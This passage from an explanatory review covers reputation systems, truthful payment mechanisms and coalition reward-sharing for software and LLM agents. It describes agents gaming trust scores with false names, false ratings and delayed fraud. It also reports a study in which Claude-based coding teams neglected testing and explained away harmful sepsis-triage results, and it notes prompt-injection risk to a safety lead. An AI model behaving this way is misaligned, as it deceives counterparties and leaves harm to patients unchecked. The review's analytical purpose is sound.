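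Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted a single score for each agent that reflected everyone's experience. Their setting was file sharing, where malicious members offered fake files. Each agent subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other agent, sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. If A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C, and these give 0.4 and 0.8 of theirs to D, then A's trust in D is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. A can go on to ask the friends of its friends, and so on. The scores eventually settle at the same values for everyone:

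*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*.

Here *t* is the list of scores, *C* is the table of how much each agent trusts each other agent, and *p* gives a share of trust to a few agents chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. At every step, a fraction *a* of the trust returns to these chosen agents. Otherwise, a group of dishonest agents that trusted only one another would keep all the trust that reached it.

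In simulations where 40% of the agents were cheats vouching for one another, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. But it requires someone to choose the trusted agents, and one bad choice undermines the scores.

### Shedding a bad name

The simplest way to stop a bad contractor from starting again under a new name is to give newcomers a low score. If the manager uses (successes + 1) / (trials + 10) instead, a newcomer scores 0.1 and the contractor with 2 successes in 12 jobs scores 0.14, so it is better off keeping its name. But an honest newcomer needs eight successes in a row to reach 0.5, and few managers will want to hire it before then. SPORAS, an older rating system that Huynh and colleagues review, starts newcomers at the lowest possible score, which removes any gain from a new name but may discourage honest agents from joining.

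EigenTrust also starts newcomers at zero, but it gives the agents with that score, as a group, a 10% chance of selection. An attacker can fill this group with thousands of names, cheat once under each and discard it. Managers will then almost never pick an honest newcomer. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making names harder to obtain, for instance by requiring newcomers to read distorted text that a computer can't. A marketplace for software agents can't use a test meant to keep software out, so it would need a fee, a deposit or proof of identity.

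### False ratings

A dishonest agent can also corrupt other agents' ratings by falsely praising its partners or criticising its rivals. Checking each witness's reliability, as TRAVOS does, works against both but requires repeated dealings with the same witnesses. Discarding unusual opinions doesn't require this history, but it fails once liars are in the majority, which can easily happen if agents can create new identities freely.

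EigenTrust has a different weakness because it assumes agents that provide good files also give honest opinions. Kamvar and colleagues tested "spies", which always provided good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for cheats. This strategy needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when cheats mixed good and fake files themselves. TRAVOS would be harder to fool in this way, since it judges a witness by its opinions, not its work.

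Reputation systems can also pay for honest reports. Huynh and colleagues describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which brokers buy reports and sell the combined reputations, at prices that make agents gradually lose money if they report falsely. This guarantee holds only if reports are limited to two values, "cheated" and "cooperated". In a later scheme by Jurca and Faltings, honest reporting is one of several stable outcomes, so a group of raters might settle on the same false report.

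### Cheating after a good record

A contractor can build a good reputation on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. If it succeeds at all of its first 98 jobs, it scores 0.99. If it then accepts a job worth a thousand times as much as each of those and keeps the money without doing the work, its score falls only to 0.98. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not deal with an agent that sends a virus once in every hundred files.

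Giving recent ratings more weight makes the score react faster. If a client hires a contractor once per round and has rated every job 1, a single fraud rated −1 lowers the contractor's score from 1 to about 0.65 with the settings that Huynh and colleagues used. An honest contractor that fails once through bad luck suffers the same drop. But those settings also keep only the client's last ten ratings, so after ten more good jobs the fraud is gone from the record and the contractor can cheat again.

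Keeping separate records for small and large jobs helps more, because a contractor then can't use a record of translating menus to qualify for translating a merger contract. Teacy and colleagues recommend separating records by kind of obligation, though not specifically by size. However, few contractors will have a record for large jobs. Alternatively, a manager can entrust a contractor with less than the contractor would lose in future business, or require a deposit to cover the difference.

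### Paying agents to tell the truth about each other

Managers in these systems use reputation to choose a contractor, but no rule makes contractors state their prices truthfully or witnesses give honest opinions. Porter and colleagues' payment rule is meant to make contractors report their own reliability truthfully. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, by Ramchurn and colleagues, adds reports about a contractor from other agents, who may be rival bidders with a reason to criticise it.

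Each agent reports its own cost and its estimate of every agent's chance of success. The manager averages the estimates for each agent, weighted by how much it values each source, and picks the agent with the highest expected surplus (value times chance of success, minus cost).

In the paper's example, a job is worth 1 and two agents can do it at no cost. Agent 1 rates itself at 0.6 and agent 2 at 1. Agent 2 rates agent 1 at 0.8 and itself at 0.6. The averages are 0.7 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2, so agent 2 should get the job. But agent 1 can report 0 for agent 2, which lowers agent 2's average to 0.3. Under a simple extension of Porter and colleagues' rule, agent 1 then wins and pays a charge of 0.6, based on agent 2's report alone. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 from the lie.

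The new rule pays losers as well as the winner, and the payments depend on whether the job succeeds. On success, the winner receives the value of the job minus a fixed deduction, and on failure it pays the deduction. A loser's payment is the same, minus the winner's reported cost. With a deduction of 0.6, both agents in the example receive 0.4 on success and pay 0.6 on failure.

| Agent 1's rating of agent 2 | Winner | Chance of success | Agent 1's expected gain, old rule | Agent 1's expected gain, new rule |
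|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | Agent 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 0 (false) | Agent 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |

Every agent now expects to receive the total surplus minus an amount that its own reports can't affect, so it gains most when the best agent wins. Ramchurn and colleagues prove that the mechanism is truthful and chooses the best allocation, and that honest agents never expect a loss if the deduction is small enough. They extend the proof to many managers and tasks.

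The proof that honesty is an agent's best strategy, whatever the others report, depends on each agent taking the others' opinions about reliability as true when it works out its own prospects. Without that assumption, honesty is best only if everyone else is honest too. The result also applies only to a single round. In repeated rounds, an agent might accept early losses to spread false information about a competitor.

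The manager must also report truthfully whether the job succeeded, although it could collect money by falsely declaring a failure. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that it won't, because it wants good contractors to stay in business. This is reasonable for a regular client but not for one that needs only a single job.

Paying the losers is expensive too. If ten agents each expected 0.2, the manager would pay 2 for a job worth 1 unless it could raise the deduction. An agent with several names could collect several payments, so limiting each party to one name matters even more here than in an ordinary auction. Finding the best allocation is also slow. With 20 managers and 15 contractors, the worst case took 34 seconds for 5 tasks and three days for 10.

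### Ev-Trust

*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reputation system for markets of LLM agents. A client combines its own experience of a provider with the opinions of agents it trusts, multiplying each opinion by its trust in the agent who gave it. To update its own trust in the provider, the client checks whether each reply is close in meaning to the request and meets any explicit conditions, such as a required format. It also measures "drift", the distance between the reply and the average of the provider's earlier replies. High drift lowers trust, since it may mean that a good provider has begun to cheat.

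Drift is a doubtful sign of dishonesty when tasks vary. An agent that translates a letter and then fills in a table will produce very different text because the tasks differ, while a fraudulent translation can look much like an honest one.

Wang and colleagues also calculate when honesty can survive in such a market. Honest providers resist invasion by a few cheats if

α > (*c* − *δ*) / (*r* × Δ),

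where α is the weight a provider gives to future business, *c* is the cost of good work, *δ* is what fraud costs the provider (including any penalty), *r* is the price paid to trusted providers and Δ is how much likelier clients are to choose a trusted provider than a distrusted one. If good work costs 5, fraud costs 1, the price is 10 and Δ is 0.4, then α must exceed 1. If poor records halve Δ to 0.2, α must exceed 2.

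The formula also shows why easily replaced names are dangerous. If a provider can cheat and return under a new name, it then competes as a newcomer, so Δ should measure the gap between a trusted provider and a newcomer, which is smaller than the gap between a trusted provider and a known cheat.

The test market had 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano for 100 rounds. The experimenters assigned some of them bad behaviour, including providers that served clients well at first and then turned to fraud. They compared Ev-Trust with versions of EigenTrust, the Beta Reputation System and a payment rule meant to encourage truthfulness. The table shows how often clients dealt with bad providers, as a share of all interactions:

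| Provider's behaviour | Ev-Trust | EigenTrust | Beta Reputation System | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, then fraud | 9.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Low quality throughout | 14.2% | 10.1% | 15.8% | 11.8% |
| Random quality | 10.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| All three | 34.2% | 31.2% | 38.6% | 46.1% |

Ev-Trust was best against providers that turned to fraud, but EigenTrust, a system more than twenty years older, led to fewer dealings with bad providers overall. Clients that gave reversed ratings took part in 3.1% of interactions under Ev-Trust, compared with 30.4% under EigenTrust. In Ev-Trust, providers also rate clients and can refuse those they distrust. When Wang and colleagues added a wave of malicious agents in round 60, equal to 30% of the population, trust recovered under Ev-Trust, while the other systems struggled.

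New agents started with a trust score of 0.5, and fraudulent providers' scores stayed well below those of normal providers. In the test, fraudulent providers could not rejoin under a new name, although the starting score would reward them for doing so.

### When the agent behind a name changes

All these systems treat past behaviour under a name as evidence of future behaviour under that name. Teacy and colleagues explicitly assume that behaviour does not change over time, and call the assumption unsafe. It is even less safe for LLM agents, because a provider can replace the model or rewrite the prompt overnight without changing the agent's name or address.

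Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90 of 100 jobs, and its provider then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds half the time. After ten jobs with the new model, five of them successful, the beta formula still gives the agent a score of 0.86. After 100 jobs with the new model, the score is 0.70. Weighting recent jobs more heavily makes the score fall faster, but the first clients after the switch still have no warning.

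A marketplace could start a new record for an agent whenever its model, prompt or tools change. Honest providers would then lose their reputation each time they improved an agent, so they might put off improvements or make them without reporting them, which an A2A client could not detect. It would be fairer to keep part of the old record after a declared change and check the next few jobs more closely.

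The operator can also change. When the owner of an ERC-8004 identity transfers it, clients' feedback goes with it, so someone who wants to cheat on a large job could buy a good record instead of building one. A record attached to a company that clients can hold responsible is harder to sell, though it is weaker evidence about any particular agent.

### What LLM protocols do about reputation

A2A has no message for rating a contractor, and its Agent Card has no standard field for a contractor's track record. ERC-8004 adds public ratings but leaves other developers to decide which reviewers to believe. Xiong and colleagues found that 59% to 91% of ERC-8004 reviewers looked like Sybils, which suggests that a plain average of the ratings is worth little. A client could adapt the TRAVOS method by comparing each reviewer's past ratings with the client's own results, but only after it had used some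 of the agents that the reviewer rated.

Ev-Trust adopts some of the older work and reinvents some of it. Wang and colleagues cite EigenTrust and the work of Jurca and Faltings, but not TRAVOS, FIRE or trust-based mechanism design. Their system responds to sudden fraud and weights ratings by source. However, it does not check opinions against later results, as TRAVOS does, and a bad agent can still gain by changing its name.

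## Forming teams and sharing the reward

Some jobs need skills that no single agent has, so several agents have to form a coalition and share the reward. They can then lie in new ways, by misstating what a group could achieve, which skills they bring to it, or how many of them there are.

*An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents* (Rahwan and Jennings, 2007) divides coalition formation into three activities. The agents split into groups, each group pools its resources to produce as much value as it can, and the members divide that value. These activities affect one another because an agent's choice of group depends on the share it expects.

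Three agents can form seven coalitions, counting an agent alone as a coalition of one. With *n* agents there are 2^*n* − 1, which is more than 33 million for 25 agents. Coordination takes more effort as a group grows, so a larger group may do worse than a smaller one. Somebody therefore has to work out what the possible groups are worth before deciding whether all the agents should join together.

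### Shehory and Kraus's algorithm

In 1998, Shehory and Kraus published an algorithm that spreads this work over the agents. It limits coalitions to *k* members, which keeps the number of possible groups manageable. As Rahwan and Jennings summarise it, each agent takes the following steps:

1. It lists every coalition of up to *k* agents that includes itself.
2. It contacts another agent on the list and commits to calculating the values of some of the coalitions they have in common.
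3. It records these commitments, and the other agent deletes those coalitions from its own list.
4. It calculates the values it has committed to.
5. It contacts further agents until there is nobody left to contact.

The agents then choose among the coalitions. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* describes a 1995 version of the method as greedy: at each step, the agents settle on the coalition that looks best instead of comparing every way of dividing themselves up. The result is within a known factor of the best possible under the size limit.

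In step 4, an agent has to trust what the other members of a group say they can do in order to value the group, and all the other agents then have to trust the value it reports. An agent calculates values only for groups it could join, so a self-interested agent has a stake in every value it reports. It could overstate the value of a group that would pay it well, or make up values to save effort. Shehory and Kraus designed the algorithm for agents that want the best total result, and such agents have no reason to do either.

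The algorithm also duplicates a lot of work. With 25 agents and no size limit, Rahwan and Jennings counted 383 million redundant calculations, about eleven for every possible coalition. Their own algorithm has none, because all agents use the same ordered lists of coalitions and each uses a formula to work out which parts of the lists to calculate, without sending any messages.

Having only one agent calculate each group's value is far more efficient, but it makes a false number harder to notice. If two agents valued the same group, they could compare their answers, as volunteer computing projects do with extra copies of a task. Rahwan and Jennings assume that agents do their share and report truthfully, and leave it to future work to give self-interested agents a reason to do so.

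### The Shapley value and false names

The best-known rule for dividing a reward is the Shapley value. Imagine that the agents join the coalition one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the value it adds on joining. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

Sh(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*w*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *w*(*P*)],

where *w* is the value of a group, *P* is the set of agents that joined before *i*, and the sum covers all *n*! orders.

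Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues show in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* how an agent can use false names to increase its share under this rule. Suppose a task is worth 1 and needs skills a, b and c. Agent 1 has a, and agent 2 has b and c. Whichever agent joins second completes the set and adds the whole value, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If agent 2 poses as two agents, one with b and one with c, each of the three names comes last in a third of the orders and receives 1/3, so agent 2 collects 2/3.

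As with false-name bids in auctions, preventing the problem requires giving something up. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no division rule can resist false names while also treating agents with equal contributions equally and handing out the whole value. The example above is enough to prove this, because equal treatment requires shares of 1/2 each with two names and 1/3 each with three.

### Paying skills instead of agents

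One solution is to calculate a share for each skill and give each agent the total for the skills it declares. The number of names an agent uses then doesn't affect its reward. But in the example, agent 2 now receives 2/3 without lying, so agent 1 is no better off than under the false-name attack.

Paying by skill also gives agents a reason to hide skills. Suppose the task needs skill a and either b or c, and agent 2 has both b and c. The Shapley value is 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c, so agent 2 receives 1/3. If it hides c, b appears as essential as a, and agent 2 receives 1/2.

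Yokoo and colleagues therefore propose the anonymity-proof core. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by leaving. In the anonymity-proof version, the division must be in the core when each skill counts as a separate agent, and no agent may gain by hiding a skill. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, offer an alternative that is easier to compute. It takes the Shapley value of each skill when every possible skill is present, and divides the actual value in proportion to those figures among the skills that agents declare. For agent 2 in the second example, the rules work out as follows:

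| Rule | Declares b and c | Uses two names | Hides c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value by agent | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value by skill | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Under the first rule, agent 2 would lose by using false names here, but two separate agents with b and c would gain by posing as one. The last two rules remove the incentive for all three tricks, but each has a drawback.

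The anonymity-proof core gives the whole reward to the holder of *a*, because either of the others is replaceable. For some tasks this core does not exist. A relaxed version always exists, but under it some group may do better by leaving.

The anonymity-proof Shapley value always exists, but it gives up some fairness. If only a and b are present, each is equally necessary, yet a receives 4/5 and b 1/5. It can also pay for a skill that adds nothing. Ohta and colleagues show that this is unavoidable with a task that either a and b or c and d can complete:

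- If only a, b and d are present, d is useless. Suppose it therefore receives nothing, so that a and b share the full value of 1.
- When all four skills are present, an agent with a, b and c could hide c and collect that 1. To prevent this, the rule must pay a, b and c at least 1 between them.
- The same argument applies to every set of three skills. There are four such sets and each skill is in three of them, so the total payment must be at least 4/3, more than the task is worth.

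In simulations with randomly generated values and 3 to 12 skills, the new division differed from the ordinary Shapley value by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest distortion on average. But the new division does not ensure that groups stay together. In the second example, with three separate agents, a and b together receive 5/6 but could get the full 1 by leaving c out.

Yokoo and colleagues also consider keeping the ordinary Shapley value, because it can take an impractical amount of computation for an agent to work out whether using false names would increase its reward. The computation gives little protection against an agent with only two skills, since it can split them in only one way.

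### Skills that anyone can copy

These results rest on two assumptions that fit language models poorly. The first is that no agent can claim a skill it lacks, because the coalition would find out as soon as it called on that skill. But a bad translation may go unnoticed for a long time. The second is that every skill is unique, so no one can claim the same skill under two names. Yokoo and colleagues left duplicate skills to later work, but an LLM provider can create them by starting another copy of an agent.

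Suppose a carmaker's recall notice needs one editor and any one of five translators, and the finished notice is worth 1. A translator adds value only if it joins second, straight after the editor, so its Shapley value is 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. If one provider registers a copy of its translator, each of the six translators receives 1/7 × 1/6 = 1/42. The provider collects two of these shares, or 1/21, 43% more than before. Paying by skill does not prevent this gain if the rule counts the copy's skill as a new one.

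### Groups that break away

A coalition may be unstable even when its members are honest. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* gives an example with three postmen who would each walk 4 units alone. One postman can deliver any two bags in 5 units and all three in 8, so a pair saves 3 units and the whole group saves 4. A pair can gain by leaving unless its members receive at least 3 between them. Satisfying all three pairs requires a total of at least 4.5, but the group has only 4 to share, so some pair can always do better on its own.

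They also simplify the Shapley value. The agents draw a single random order, and each receives the value it adds to the group when it joins. On average, this equals its Shapley value, and it requires valuing only *n* groups instead of every possible group. But the first agent to join receives nothing, so agents may try to rig the order. To prevent this, each agent chooses an order, encrypts it and sends it to the others. The agents release their keys only after everyone has sent an order. The final order combines all of these, so it is random if at least one agent is honest.

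The method resembles a commit-and-reveal auction and has a similar weakness. The last agent to release its key can work out the result before sending the key and withhold it if it dislikes its place. The agents would need a penalty for withholding a key, or a rule for continuing without the missing order.

### Lies among more than two agents

Yagodnick and Rosenschein observed that most research on coalitions assumed agents were truthful or knew everything about each other. They extended the postmen's all-or-nothing lottery to larger groups, with odds based on the Shapley value, and found that the same kinds of lies can benefit an agent as in the two-agent case. The main danger is again decoys, invented tasks that a liar can produce on demand.

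However, decoys become harder to use in larger groups. With two agents, the one with the higher-cost tasks can invent letters along its own route that may help it and never hurt it. Yagodnick and Rosenschein found no such simple rule for larger groups, because whether a decoy helps or harms the liar depends on how all the agents' costs combine.

Sharing the savings equally can drive members away, even though it looks simpler. In Yagodnick and Rosenschein's example, two postmen serve the same addresses at a cost of 8 each, and a third serves an address in another direction at a cost of 6. One trip can cover the shared addresses, so the group saves 8, and an equal split gives each postman 2⅔. The first two then receive 5⅓ between them, but they could leave the third out and keep all 8. The Shapley value gives the first two 4 each and the third nothing.

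### Unreliable members

Agents often have to guess the value of a coalition. According to Yagodnick and Rosenschein, Ketchpel pointed out in 1994 that two agents may expect different values from the same partnership and both be wrong, and adapted a method for forming pairs to allow for this.

A manager can account for reliability by multiplying a task's value by the probability that the group completes it. If a task worth 100 needs three members, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the group's expected value is 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. If one member claims 0.9 but its true probability is 0.5, the expected value is only 40.5, and the manager overestimates it by 32.4.

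Records of past jobs would give better estimates than members' claims, and it is difficult to design payments that make members claim honestly. Porter and colleagues' impossibility result applies whenever the value of tasks depends on how they are combined, which is usually why agents form a coalition.

### How LLM teams choose their members

Most of this theory concerns agents that choose their own partners, but in many LLM teams a developer chooses for them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built magelab, a framework in which a single file lists each agent's model, role, tools, contacts and first tasks. Each software team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder. Nobody compared the value of different teams, and the agents had no reward to divide.

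Other systems choose members by their estimated contribution. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, an outside model excluded the agents with the worst answers. But scoring agents individually can mislead. A third copy of a strong model may score well and still add little, because it makes the same mistakes as the other two.

The Shapley value measures what an agent adds to a team, but calculating it for nine agents means testing 511 different teams. With Zlotkin and Rosenschein's shortcut, a developer could instead add agents in a random order and test the team after each addition, which takes nine tests per order, then average each agent's contribution over several orders.

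### Free riding and diffusion of responsibility

When agents share a reward, each has a reason to leave work to the others. Suppose nine agents share the earnings equally, and a final check would cost one of them 2 and save the group 9. The agent that runs the check receives only 1 of the 9, so it loses 1 overall, although the group gains 7.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar failure in agents that had nothing to gain by it. They asked single agents and teams to build software with two conflicting goals, using five of Anthropic's Claude models and about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost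 $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 1 to 5 points with the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

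The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, discovered fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Some treated a harmful result as another agent's job or explained it away. Developers want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and these failures came partly from agents doing so when they should have acted.

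The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after the researchers accounted for whether agents had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

| Change | Gain | Gain not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
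| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. It seems to have helped by making agents' decisions more cautious, though it did not make them test more. The lead and document together were the most reliable arrangement on both software tasks, but they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

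Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. Sharing the duty among all eight seems to let each one leave it to the others.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. A language model judged from transcripts whether agents had tested and fixed the program, and the runs where they had may have differed in other ways. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent, but most other models had smaller gaps to begin with. All the models were from the Claude family.

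A safety lead also creates a security risk because it can change every file. This goes against the principle of least privilege, and a prompt injection that reached the lead could do more damage than one that reached an ordinary coder. A lead that could only report problems would be safer but might achieve less. When coders had to refer safety concerns to the project manager, who could read files but not edit them, the gap on the sepsis task remained.

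### One owner or several

The theory of dividing rewards is of little use when one owner runs the whole team. Rahwan and Jennings make the same point about cooperative agents, which care about the total rather than their own share. It still matters who is on the team and whether somebody checks the combined result. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents neglected that check even though they had no conflict of interest, so a better division of rewards would not have helped.

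If the editor and the translators of the recall notice belong to different companies, the shares matter again, because each company has a reason to hide skills, add copies or threaten to leave. The carmaker can avoid dividing a joint reward by hiring each agent separately at an agreed price, or by hiring one contractor that pays the rest, but it then faces the problems of auctions or subcontracts instead. A division rule is most useful when companies bid together and nobody can price their contributions separately.

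A2A does not include the defences from coalition theory. Each Agent Card describes one agent, and the protocol has no rule for dividing a joint reward. Teams with a single owner do not need such a rule, but companies that bid together have to agree on their shares outside the protocol. Srinivasan and colleagues trace diffusion of responsibility to social psychology of the 1960s and cite textbooks on multi-agent systems, but they do not discuss coalition formation in their review of earlier work. The anonymity-proof rules do not cover agents that can copy their skills, so they would need to be extended before a protocol could adopt them.
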